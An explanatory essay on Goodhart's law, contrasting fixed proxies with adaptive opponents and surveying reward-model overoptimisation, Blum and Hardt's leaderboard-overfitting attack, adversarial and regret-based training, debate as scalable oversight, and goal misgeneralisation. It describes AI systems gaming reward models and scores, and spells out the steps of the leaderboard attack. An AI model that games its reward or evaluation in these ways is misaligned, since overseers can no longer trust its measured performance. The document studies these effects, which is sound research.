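# Goodhart's law under fixed objectives and under adaptive opponents

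## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide to something once people start optimising the measure. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. It now comes up wherever people use measures to guide decisions, including in management, schools, public policy and the training of artificial intelligence. Most people know it in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

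In *Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir's Shortform*, a page of brief comments on the forum LessWrong, Sudhir argued that Goodhart's law applies only to a fixed objective. He argued that designers can in principle beat the law when the objective is the outcome of a game against agents who can adapt. Sudhir, who works at the University of Warwick on problems involving both markets and AI, thought this ought to be well known, though he had seen no explicit reference for it.

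### A money target that failed

Goodhart's memoir of his working life, *Whither Now?* (1997), describes the episode behind the law. A central bank wants low inflation but cannot set inflation directly, so it looks for something it can influence more directly that moves with inflation. Around 1970, Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England estimated how much money the British public wanted to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (£M3, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits), and the Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure.

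The Bank then used that relationship to argue for ending the direct limits on bank credit, which the authorities had imposed almost continuously since 1939. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, interest rates alone could keep money growth in check. The authorities removed the limits in 1971. The banks, now free to compete, began to offer much better rates on large deposits. At times these rates were so high relative to lending rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed, which added to £M3 without anyone buying anything. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart's equation broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it.

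M1 meanwhile behaved much as before. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad. Equations for money demand failed in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He turned this into a joke at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his short first-person account, gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He admits that the evidence was thin, consisting of some limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. Critics blamed the British surge on lax policy. The oil shock of 1973 also disturbed many relationships at once, but it does not explain why the chosen aggregates failed worst.

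A second failure fits Strathern's wording more closely, because by then £M3 was an official target. The Thatcher government had made it the centrepiece of its financial strategy, despite the Bank's warnings that its link to incomes was too weak to justify this. In the summer of 1980 the authorities removed the "corset", a limit on the growth of interest-bearing deposits that banks had learned to avoid by routing business elsewhere, and that business returned to their books. The Bank had forecast that £M3 would rise by somewhat over 2% in June, but it rose by nearly 5%. If the old relationship had held, a burst of spending and inflation would have followed. Incomes did not surge, and inflation fell at about the rate the government had always wanted.

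Neither episode required anyone to try to fool the Bank of England. The original relationship need not have been an accident of the data either. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that a regularity can be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The Lucas critique in economics is a more formal version of this idea. When the authorities change how they control people, those people have a reason to behave differently, so forecasts based on their old behaviour go wrong. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives priority to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who seems to have noticed before Goodhart that people exploit the metrics by which others judge them.

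### Proxies and games

In the British case, low inflation was the *true goal*, meaning what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. £M3 was the *proxy*, the measure that people optimise in place of the true goal. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the plainer example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. A price per line is a *fixed objective*, a proxy that does not change in response to whoever is optimising it, so the thousandth line of padding earns as much as the first. *Overoptimisation* happens when the proxy still rises while the true goal falls, as when programmers go on padding after it has begun to make their programs worse.

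Engineers who train language models often build a proxy called a *reward model*. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train the reward model to predict such choices. They then train a second model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stays fixed during this second stage, like the price per line, unless the engineers update it.

The rules of chess set a *payoff*, which is what a game awards to each player: one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. How many points a style of play earns depends on the opponent. Winning at chess is therefore a *game-set objective*, one whose value for the system depends on what adaptive opponents do. An *adaptive opponent* is an agent that changes its behaviour to find and use the system's current weaknesses, like a club player who notices that a colleague mishandles one opening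 and plays it against them every week. A program can provide its own opponents through *self-play*, which means training against current or past copies of itself.

In some games, a player can also work out the *minimax value*, the best result they can guarantee against the strongest opponent the game allows. In noughts and crosses, it is a draw. A *judge* is a person or model that decides who has won when no rule can settle it, as in a formal debate. *Co-evolution*, the broadest of these terms, covers any two systems, or a system and its evaluator, that change in response to each other, as spammers and spam filters do.

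### What Sudhir claims

Sudhir's comment makes three claims. One is that Goodhart's law is about fixed objectives. The examples above suggest why. A programmer who discovers padding can keep profiting from it for as long as IBM pays by the line, whereas a chess trap stops earning points once opponents have learned the refutation. Sudhir's shorthand for this is "The enemy is smart," meaning that a capable opponent will exploit any gap between the score and real skill.

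Sudhir also claims that opponents can help without bringing the objective closer to the true goal. He thinks a steady supply of *adversarial examples*, inputs chosen deliberately to make a system go wrong, is enough. John_Maxwell, another LessWrong commenter, gives the example of a close-up of the sun that a cat detector labels as a cat. In adversarial training, the designer trains the system on such cases. If new ones keep arriving, memorising the old ones should do little good, so the system should have to learn something more general. Sudhir cites no experiment to support this expectation.

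The remaining claim is about *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Sudhir suspects that the power of adaptive opponents is the basic reason any reasonable method would involve several agents. He gives the example of debate, in which two systems argue against each other before a judge. A checklist written by the weaker party is a fixed proxy, and the stronger party can learn to satisfy it without doing the work. A second strong system might find the faults the supervisor would miss.

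These claims are not equally certain. In chess, it is close to obvious that a moving target is harder to exploit than a fixed one. The claim that hard cases produce general competence is a prediction about training, and it could hold in one setting and fail in another. The claim about oversight depends on both, and also on a supervisor who can recognise a real fault when an opponent points it out. Commenters on the thread objected that the proxy merely moves to whoever evaluates the contest or selects the hard cases, and that such contests are unstable because one side tends to dominate.

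### Four variants, one of them awkward for the claim

Researchers in AI alignment already had an account of Goodhart's law that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a LessWrong post of December 2017, Scott Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms and explained them all with basketball examples. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then defined the mechanisms formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

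*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the true goal plus random error, then picking the highest scores also picks large errors. Height helps in basketball, yet a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best in the game, whom Garrabrant put at 6 ft 3 in. *Extremal* Goodhart arises because conditions at extreme values of the proxy may differ from the ordinary conditions in which people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces to walk. In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a person who takes up basketball in the hope of growing taller. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent learns what the proxy is and arranges for high scores to serve some other end, as aspiring professionals may do by lying about their height.

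An opponent who searches for weaknesses seems most useful against the extremal kind, since it would look for inputs with a high score and little real worth. Noise is harder to address, as Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact measure has the regressional effect. Garrabrant also calls this effect the most benign of the four, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet when noise is the only problem.

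The adversarial kind is where the trouble lies for Sudhir. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of it. A regulator has a goal $G_R$ but can select only on a metric

$$M_R = G_R + X,$$

where $X$ is everything else that moves the metric. An agent with a different goal, $G_A$, sees this choice and then does some selecting of its own, favouring states of the world in which

$$M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

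is high. Suppose that $X$ averages zero and has nothing to do with $G_A$. Then over all possible states $M_A$ has no correlation with what the agent wants, because a high $M_A$ can come from two large positive numbers or from two large negative ones. But the regulator keeps only the states with a high $M_R$, and those tend to have a high $X$. Among them, a high $M_A$ does go with a high $G_A$. The agent has prepared the ground, and the regulator's own selection delivers the result.

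In adversarial Goodhart, an agent adapts and the measure gets worse. Garrabrant calls this the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, which fits the story of the British banks. He therefore blames the failure on adaptation by other agents, which Sudhir proposes as the remedy.

### Who is doing the adapting

Most of the conflict comes from different assumptions about which party adapts. In the regulator's model, the agent moves second and the metric stays fixed, whereas Sudhir has in mind a measure or test that changes in response to the agent.

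The first case is the system being measured. Examples are the banks and the people in Hanoi who, according to AI Safety Book's *Robustness*, responded to a bounty on rat tails by cutting off tails while the rat population grew. Arbital points out that even an optimiser with no ill will, just looking for high scores, tends to land where the score overstates the true value, because those places are over-represented among the high scores.

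Rivals for the same score can also adapt. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim's follow-up to his work with Garrabrant, lists ways in which several agents can spoil one another's optimisation. One agent might feed false reviews into a rating system, or a chess engine might choose the openings its victim plays worst. Both exploit a weakness, but they are rewarded for different things. A false review makes the rating a poorer guide to whatever people are rating, whereas the chess engine scores only by beating its victim at actual chess, which reveals something true about how well the victim plays.

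The measurer can also revise the measure. In his paper on metrics, Manheim recommends keeping a metric secret, randomising it or choosing it after the fact, and imagining beforehand how participants would game it. He warns that secrecy reduces trust. Revision can also go wrong because authorities who have announced a target want to show success, so they may tolerate manipulation when they see it. Goodhart noticed this among central bankers. In the early 1980s the British government did revise its measure, moving from £M3 to a set of narrow and broad monetary targets.

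The fourth party is an opponent whose job is to expose weaknesses, such as the outside testers a company pays for each security hole they find in its software. The testers earn money when the system fails, and the company can repair what they report.

Sudhir's claim concerns a measurer who revises the measure and an opponent who is rewarded for exposing faults. Garrabrant's adversarial variant concerns measured systems and rivals who work against a fixed measure, so both can be right. One agent can hold more than one of these roles. In chess, the rival for the point also exposes the weakness, and in a debate between two AI systems, each side is measured while it looks for faults in the other. Hired opponents are also rewarded through a proxy, so testers paid for each hole they report may start reporting trivial ones.

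## What theory says about optimising a fixed measure

The simplest mathematical model of Goodhart's law treats the measure as the true goal plus an error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write it as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. The regulator's metric in Manheim and Garrabrant's model has the same form, but here no second agent is at work. Somebody ranks a large number of options by $M$, keeps those at the top and hopes that they also have a high $G$.

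### A winner who is half lucky

Suppose a company wants to hire one of 1,000 applicants and ranks them by a test. Each score is the applicant's ability $G$ plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winner scores about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Ability and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of the winner's score. If the winner sits the test again with fresh error, they will score about 2.3 on average.

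This example of the regressional variant shows why Garrabrant thought it benign. The winner is still far better than the average applicant, whose ability is 0, and the company makes a mistake only if it takes 4.6 to be the winner's true ability.

It can do better by testing every applicant nine times, with fresh error each time, and ranking them by their mean score. Averaging cuts the variance of the error to 1/9, and the winner's expected ability becomes

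$$\frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1 + 1/9}} \approx 3.1.$$

A perfect test would give 3.24, so nine scores recover most of the ability lost to noise. Finding more applicants is much less efficient. With a million applicants and one test each, the winner's expected ability is about 3.4, only 1.1 more than with a thousand. But it keeps rising with more applicants, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it rises without limit if the error is independent of the goal, extreme errors become rare fast enough and the goal itself has no upper bound.

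### Why the tail of the error matters

The condition about extreme errors is essential. Statisticians call the extreme part of a distribution its tail. Extreme values quickly become very rare in a light tail, as in the bell curve, but stay fairly common in a heavy tail.

To see the difference, suppose the company looks only at applicants who score above some high bar. A weak applicant needs a large error to clear it. With normal error, the larger the error an applicant needs, the smaller the margin by which they can be expected to clear the bar. Weak applicants therefore tend to clear it by less than strong ones, and a higher score still indicates a better applicant, though less and less reliably as the bar rises. With exponential error, which has a somewhat heavier tail, the expected margin is the same for everyone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang combine this error with a goal that lies between 0 and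 1, and find that beyond a certain bar the scores carry no further information about the goal, so raising the bar further neither helps nor harms.

With a power-law error, the probability of an error of size $x$ falls only in proportion to $x^{-\beta}$ for some fixed number $\beta$, and the overshoot grows with the error required. An applicant with goal value $g$ who clears a high bar $m$ then has an expected score of

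$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

With $\beta = 4$ and a bar of 10, applicants with $g = 0$ who clear the bar score 15 on average, while those with $g = 1$ score 14.5, so the worse applicants who pass have the higher average score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart. In weak Goodhart, the correlation between score and goal only falls to zero. As the company raises the bar, the expected $g$ of those who pass rises at first, then falls back towards the average of the whole pool.

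If the error in a measure is independent of the goal, selecting applicants who score above a bar cannot make their expected quality lower than the average of the whole pool. A better applicant needs less luck to clear any given bar, so they are always at least as likely to clear it. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the limiting case in which extreme selection does no better than no selection. They prove that this occurs when the error has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter.

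Harder selection can also make the measure more reliable. If a few options are so much better than the rest that the goal has a heavier power-law tail than the measure's error, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options approaches 1.

A high correlation across all the options doesn't show which case applies. With a correlation of 0.99, a power-law error and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If goal and error are both normally distributed, their corresponding approximation puts the limit at about one option in 50 billion at the same correlation of 0.99. The overall correlation mostly reflects ordinary options, but the danger comes from rare ones that the company may not have seen yet.

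Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. Engineers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. A model can raise the combined probability of all outputs whose reward is above a very high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, so that these outputs add at least $c$ to the average reward. However large $c$ is, the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, and the true value of the outputs need be no better than before.

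This proof shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely produce other models. They also examined two open reward models and found rewards that looked consistent with a light tail. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the related point that a system can stay close to its starting point and still do badly if there is a flaw in the scoring nearby. This point needs no assumption about tails.

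The assumption that the error is independent of the goal is probably the weakest. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is standard normal and the error is always light-tailed and zero on average. Only options with a goal between −1 and 1 have any error, but their errors are large. When the selection threshold is high enough, nearly all the selected options come from this group, so their average goal cannot go much above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error has its heaviest tail for the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal then falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

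El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system whose user comes to want more of whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, whereas the best available version would have scored about 56,500 on the goal. They offer this as an illustration rather than as evidence about real recommenders.

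### Using the same test set many times

Developers of machine-learning models often return to the same test set, a collection of examples with correct answers that they have kept out of training, and use each result to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this easily leads to overfitting to the test set, meaning that the model fits chance features of those examples.

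If the developers choose all their models before seeing any score, the problem is mild. Let $k$ be the number of models and $n$ the number of test examples. The probability that any of the measured error rates is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\, e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The largest error therefore grows only as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, by the exact inequality.

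When later models can depend on earlier scores, the worst case is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 0.32 for the same numbers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on competition leaderboards. The correct answers are a list of zeros and ones. The attacker submits $k$ random lists and keeps those that score at least 50%. The attacker then submits a final list made by taking the majority vote of the kept lists at each position.

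With 10,000 examples, a random list usually scores within about half a percentage point of 50%, and the lists that the attacker keeps average about 50.4%. The vote combines about 500 of these lists and scores about 57% on the test set, while its accuracy on new examples is exactly 50%. The order-of-magnitude estimate of 0.32 is larger because it leaves out constant factors. Only the final submission used the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 examples, and the leaderboard score rose well above chance while the score on 8,000 other examples stayed close to chance.

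Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a certain margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since a team can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, the leaderboard reveals little about the hidden answers. The worst-case error is then of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, or about 0.12 in the example, and it would hardly change after a million submissions. The Ladder achieves this by tracking only the best result so far, so it does not give an accurate score for every attempt. It also depends on knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

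The limits describe what a determined competitor could do, and ordinary developers may do much less damage. A simpler fix is to draw a new test set. On 10,000 fresh examples, the attacker's vote would again score around 50%, because it was fitted only to the old ones.

### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also measure some things perfectly and ignore others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes, all of which the designer values, and a proxy that counts fewer than $L$ of them. Limited resources force the system to trade some attributes against others. In the paper's example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement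 quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose such a system starts with low revenue and engagement, no attribute can fall below zero, and the optimiser treats the two attributes in each pair alike. As it raises the proxy, it passes through these states:

| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
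| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of this optimisation is useful, but the second half is overoptimisation. Noise and luck don't cause it, since repeated tests of the system would all give the same proxy score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles anywhere, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could still trade a little of that attribute for something the proxy measures. The size of the loss depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall. In the table they stop at zero, which limits the loss. If they can fall far enough, and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, the outcome will end up below any level of value the designer names.

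The designer can avoid the loss by changing the proxy along the way. At each stage, the proxy should count the attributes to which a unit of resources currently adds the most value. At the start of the example these are revenue and engagement, where a unit adds seven times as much value as it does to the other two. At the midpoint a unit adds the same value to all four, and the designer should switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a series of incomplete proxies can produce steady improvement in this way. If the system can also leave the uncounted attributes untouched at each stage, the designer can reach the best possible state.

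This gives some support to Sudhir, since a changing objective succeeds where any fixed one would eventually fail. But the result involves no opponent, and its conditions are demanding. The system must not waste resources, so it may reduce diversity only to gain revenue or engagement. Without that condition, the only strategy with a guarantee is to switch the system off immediately. The system must also change the world slowly enough for the designer to react, and it must not interfere with the updates. Above all, the designer must see how the attributes the proxy omits are changing and know how much they matter.

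### A geometric picture

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a proxy may work well for a while and then suddenly stop. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to actions further in the future. The total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. Together, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it.

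Suppose a walker in a field should go as far east as possible but has instructions to go north-north-east. The two directions are 67.5 degrees apart, so at first every step also takes the walker further east. Then they reach a fence that runs from south-east to north-west, and no direction still open to them leads both east and the way they were told to go. They can keep following the same instructions by walking north-west along the fence, but every step now takes them further west.

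A high-dimensional solid has many such fences. A proxy that points almost the same way as the true goal is less likely to go wrong at any of them, and the risk grows as optimisation continues. Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which shows that the effect can be common without being universal. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the effect occurs in practical systems.

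They also derive a stopping rule. If the designer knows the largest possible angle between proxy and goal, training can stop as soon as the proxy rises too slowly relative to how far the policy has moved. In their experiments, the rule always stopped training before the true reward began to fall, but stopping this cautiously lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of problem.

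*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from formal results on Goodhart's law that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a firm limit. The stopping rule is a partial exception, because it finds a safe point given a reliable bound on the angle. It is hard to see where such a bound would come from for a goal as vague as satisfying human preferences. Maier and colleagues also think the harmful case is plausibly the default, but the theorems don't establish this. They give the conditions for harm without showing how often real measures meet them.

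### When a fixed measure is safe, and when a fresh one helps

Some fixed measures are harmless however hard anyone optimises them. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that always overstates the true score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Any proxy that ranks the options as the goal does is safe for picking the single best one.

When options have uncertain results, a fixed measure must also rank their average results correctly. Squaring a positive score preserves the order of single results, but it makes an even chance of 0 or 10 look better than a certain 6. Karwowski and colleagues show that, in reinforcement learning, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when the angle between them is zero. A fixed measure can also be safe enough in practice, for instance if its errors are independent and light-tailed, or if the system cannot affect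 what the measure leaves out.

In the remaining cases it may help to replace the measure at random, by drawing new test questions or hiring a new examiner. How much this helps depends on how much error the versions share. In the hiring example, each score's error was independent of the others. If instead half of the error variance comes from error common to every version, perhaps because they all favour fluent talkers, the top applicant ranked on nine scores has an expected ability of 2.6 rather than 3.1. Even an unlimited number of scores would raise this only to about 2.65.

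The company would have trouble noticing. If it gave this winner a tenth test, the expected result would still be 3.9, because fluency would raise the score just as it did on the other tests. A fresh test set does expose Blum and Hardt's attacker, whose whole advantage came from chance features of the old examples. IBM's price per line of code had the same kind of fault as the company's test. IBM would still have paid for padding if it had recounted the lines or sampled different programs to count.

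## What theory says when an opponent sets the test

A fresh random test removes only the errors that vary between draws. An adaptive opponent instead picks a case that the system currently handles badly.

Let $\pi$ stand for the system, $a$ for something the opponent can do, such as asking a certain question or playing a certain opening, and $u(\pi, a)$ for the system's payoff when the two meet. If the opponent always finds the move that hurts the system most, the system's objective is

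$$J(\pi) = \min_a u(\pi, a).$$

The highest $J$ that any system can reach is the minimax value.

$J$ never changes. Given the payoffs and enough computing time, somebody could calculate $J$ for every possible system before training began, and these values would stay correct throughout. So Sudhir's contrast between a static objective and a game isn't quite right as he puts it, because a game has a static objective too. The case the system faces does change during training, because the opponent moves on to another weakness once the system has repaired the last one.

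The designer still gains a guarantee from this. By definition, $J(\pi)$ is no higher than the payoff in any case the opponent could have chosen. A system with a $J$ of 0.6 therefore earns at least 0.6 in every such case, and so averages at least 0.6 however often each case comes up. A system that scores 0.6 on a fixed test might score nothing on everything else. This guarantee is the correct part of Sudhir's claim. It holds only if the opponent can reach every case that matters and finds the worst one, and if the payoff equals the true goal.

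People use both debates and games such as Go to illustrate the claim, but only the games meet the last condition. The rules of Go determine who has won, and winning is what the designer of a Go program wants. The system can't get a high payoff without doing what the designer wants, so only the opponent's search can fall short. In a debate, the designer wants true answers, but the payoff depends on what a judge believes.

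When the payoff is a proxy, an opponent who gains from a low score looks for cases where the system scores badly. Goodhart's law concerns cases where the system scores well but performs badly. The opponent has no reason to look for those unless it can lower the score by showing the judge what is wrong.

### An exam with three kinds of question

Suppose a student has one unit of revision time to split among three kinds of question, A, B and C. Answer quality for each kind is the square root of the time spent on it, so each extra bit of time helps less than the last. The true goal is the mean quality over the three kinds. An examiner asks one question and wants the mark to be as low as possible.

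| Exam | Time on A, B, C | Mark | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test on A | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Examiner may ask anything | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Examiner may not ask C | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Examiner may ask anything, but fake answers to C get full marks | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

On a fixed test that asks only about A, the student gets full marks and knows nothing about B or C. An examiner free to choose the questions would ask about B or C, and the student would score zero. The student then gains by moving study time to the weakest kind of question until all three are equal. The resulting mark is much lower than on the fixed test, but it holds for every kind of question.

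The free examiner doesn't care about mean quality, but still pushes the student to the highest mean the student can reach with one unit of time. This supports Sudhir's idea that opponents can help without bringing the objective closer to the true goal.

In the last two rows the student neglects C for different reasons. In one, the examiner isn't allowed to ask C and would need wider powers to do so. In the other, the examiner may ask C but never does, because the marker gives full marks to fake answers and any other question produces a lower mark. A cleverer examiner or more exams wouldn't help in that case.

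A fixed exam with one question of each kind would also bring the student to 0.58. The examiner is useful when nobody can list the kinds in advance, which is usually the case outside toy examples. The examiner searches for the test that a fully informed designer would have written.

The example also makes the worst-case payoff look better than it otherwise would, because the three kinds are equally hard. Suppose that C is harder, so that its quality is half the square root of the time. The free examiner now drives the student to spend two-thirds of the time on C, and the mean quality is 0.41. The student could reach the best possible mean, 0.50, by spending one-ninth of the time on C. A worst-case payoff is therefore a proxy if the designer cares about the average, although here it still beats the fixed test on A.

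### Paying the opponent for regret

If we add a kind of question, D, that nobody can answer, the examiner always asks it. The mark is then always zero, so $J$ is zero however the student spends the time, and the student cannot use the marks to decide what to study.

The same thing can happen when the opponent is a neural network. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained one network to build mazes and another to get through them. If the builder is rewarded for every failure, it can increase its reward by walling off the goal completely. In a related test, the opponent could apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the opponent reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

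Their remedy was to reward the opponent for *regret*, which is the gap between the best possible payoff in a case and the payoff the system actually gets:

$$R(\pi, a) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', a) - u(\pi, a).$$

The best possible mark and the student's mark on question D are both zero, so the regret is zero and the examiner has no reason to ask it. With A, B and C equally hard again, a student who spends all the time on one kind could get a mark of 1 on it, so the regret on each kind is 1 minus the student's mark. The student minimizes the largest regret by splitting the time equally, which brings the true goal back to 0.58. When C is harder, minimizing the largest regret gives a mean of 0.50, which is the best possible, though this exact match is a coincidence of the numbers.

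In most real tasks, nobody knows the best possible reward. Dennis and colleagues therefore trained a third network, the antagonist, on the same mazes, in a method they called PAIRED. The builder and the antagonist both earn the antagonist's reward minus the reward of the original network, the protagonist. Since quicker solutions earn more, the builder earns the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes have to get harder as the protagonist improves.

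A commenter warned Sudhir that one side of such a contest tends to dominate, and thought that stability needs a counterweight, such as the hunger predators face when they have eaten too many of their prey. Rewarding the opponent for the agent's regret provides one, because the opponent gets no reward for a test that the agent has no chance of passing.

Dennis and colleagues tested the networks on human-designed mazes that were not used in training. In one, the Labyrinth, the PAIRED networks reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for networks trained against a pure worst-case builder and 0% for those trained on random layouts. In a second difficult maze, the PAIRED networks succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each, so PAIRED's advantage is clear, but even its networks failed in most trials.

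Dennis and colleagues also proved two results about regret. The first covers tasks where the gap in reward between success and failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either. If some policy for such a task succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising worst-case regret also produces such a policy. The second result concerns equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the builder and the antagonist are jointly making their best reply, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as small as possible. They note that training may not reach such an equilibrium.

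The antagonist may also be a weak point. If a maze is solvable but neither network can solve it, the method treats it as impossible. Likewise, if the examiner measures regret against a rival student who can't answer C, then C looks just like D, so the examiner drops C and the true goal falls to 0.47 again.

### A mouse that runs to the corner

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system learns to pursue the wrong goal because that goal worked almost everywhere in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns nearly as much as "go to the cheese". The reward is correct in every maze, but the training mazes rarely distinguish the two goals.

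Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets only within 0.01 of the optimum can produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes the mouse meets later, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each of those, its average loss will exceed 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version, but they show only that such an outcome is possible. How likely it is depends on what the training method tends to learn.

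An opponent that seeks regret would keep moving the cheese away from the corner as long as the mouse ignored the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also earns a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes. If the opponent falls short of finding the maximum regret, the bound weakens only in proportion to the shortfall. The result assumes that the mouse can see the whole maze. If it can't, the bound must allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

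This is probably the closest we have to a proof of Sudhir's claim, and its assumptions match the conditions on $J$. The opponent must be able to create the cases that distinguish the two goals, and the reward must be right in those cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases. In their experiments, regret-based training led to misgeneralisation less often than training on random mazes, though it didn't always find the policy that the theorem describes.

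An opponent that picks tests by regret can get stuck on those where regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the system but require opposite turns. The system scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. It can only guess, so it averages 0 where an informed player would get 1, and its regret is 1. In ordinary mazes the top score is 0.9, so regret never exceeds 0.9. The opponent therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the system has nothing left to learn, and the system may never become good at ordinary ones.

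Beukman and colleagues solve this in stages. They first find a policy with the smallest worst-case regret and fix its behaviour in the situations that arise in the worst mazes. They then replay the game over the remaining mazes, and repeat until none are left. The final policy keeps the original guarantee and does as well elsewhere as the fixed behaviour allows. They acknowledge that nobody could work through every maze this way on a large problem.

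### Why beating the latest opponent may not be progress

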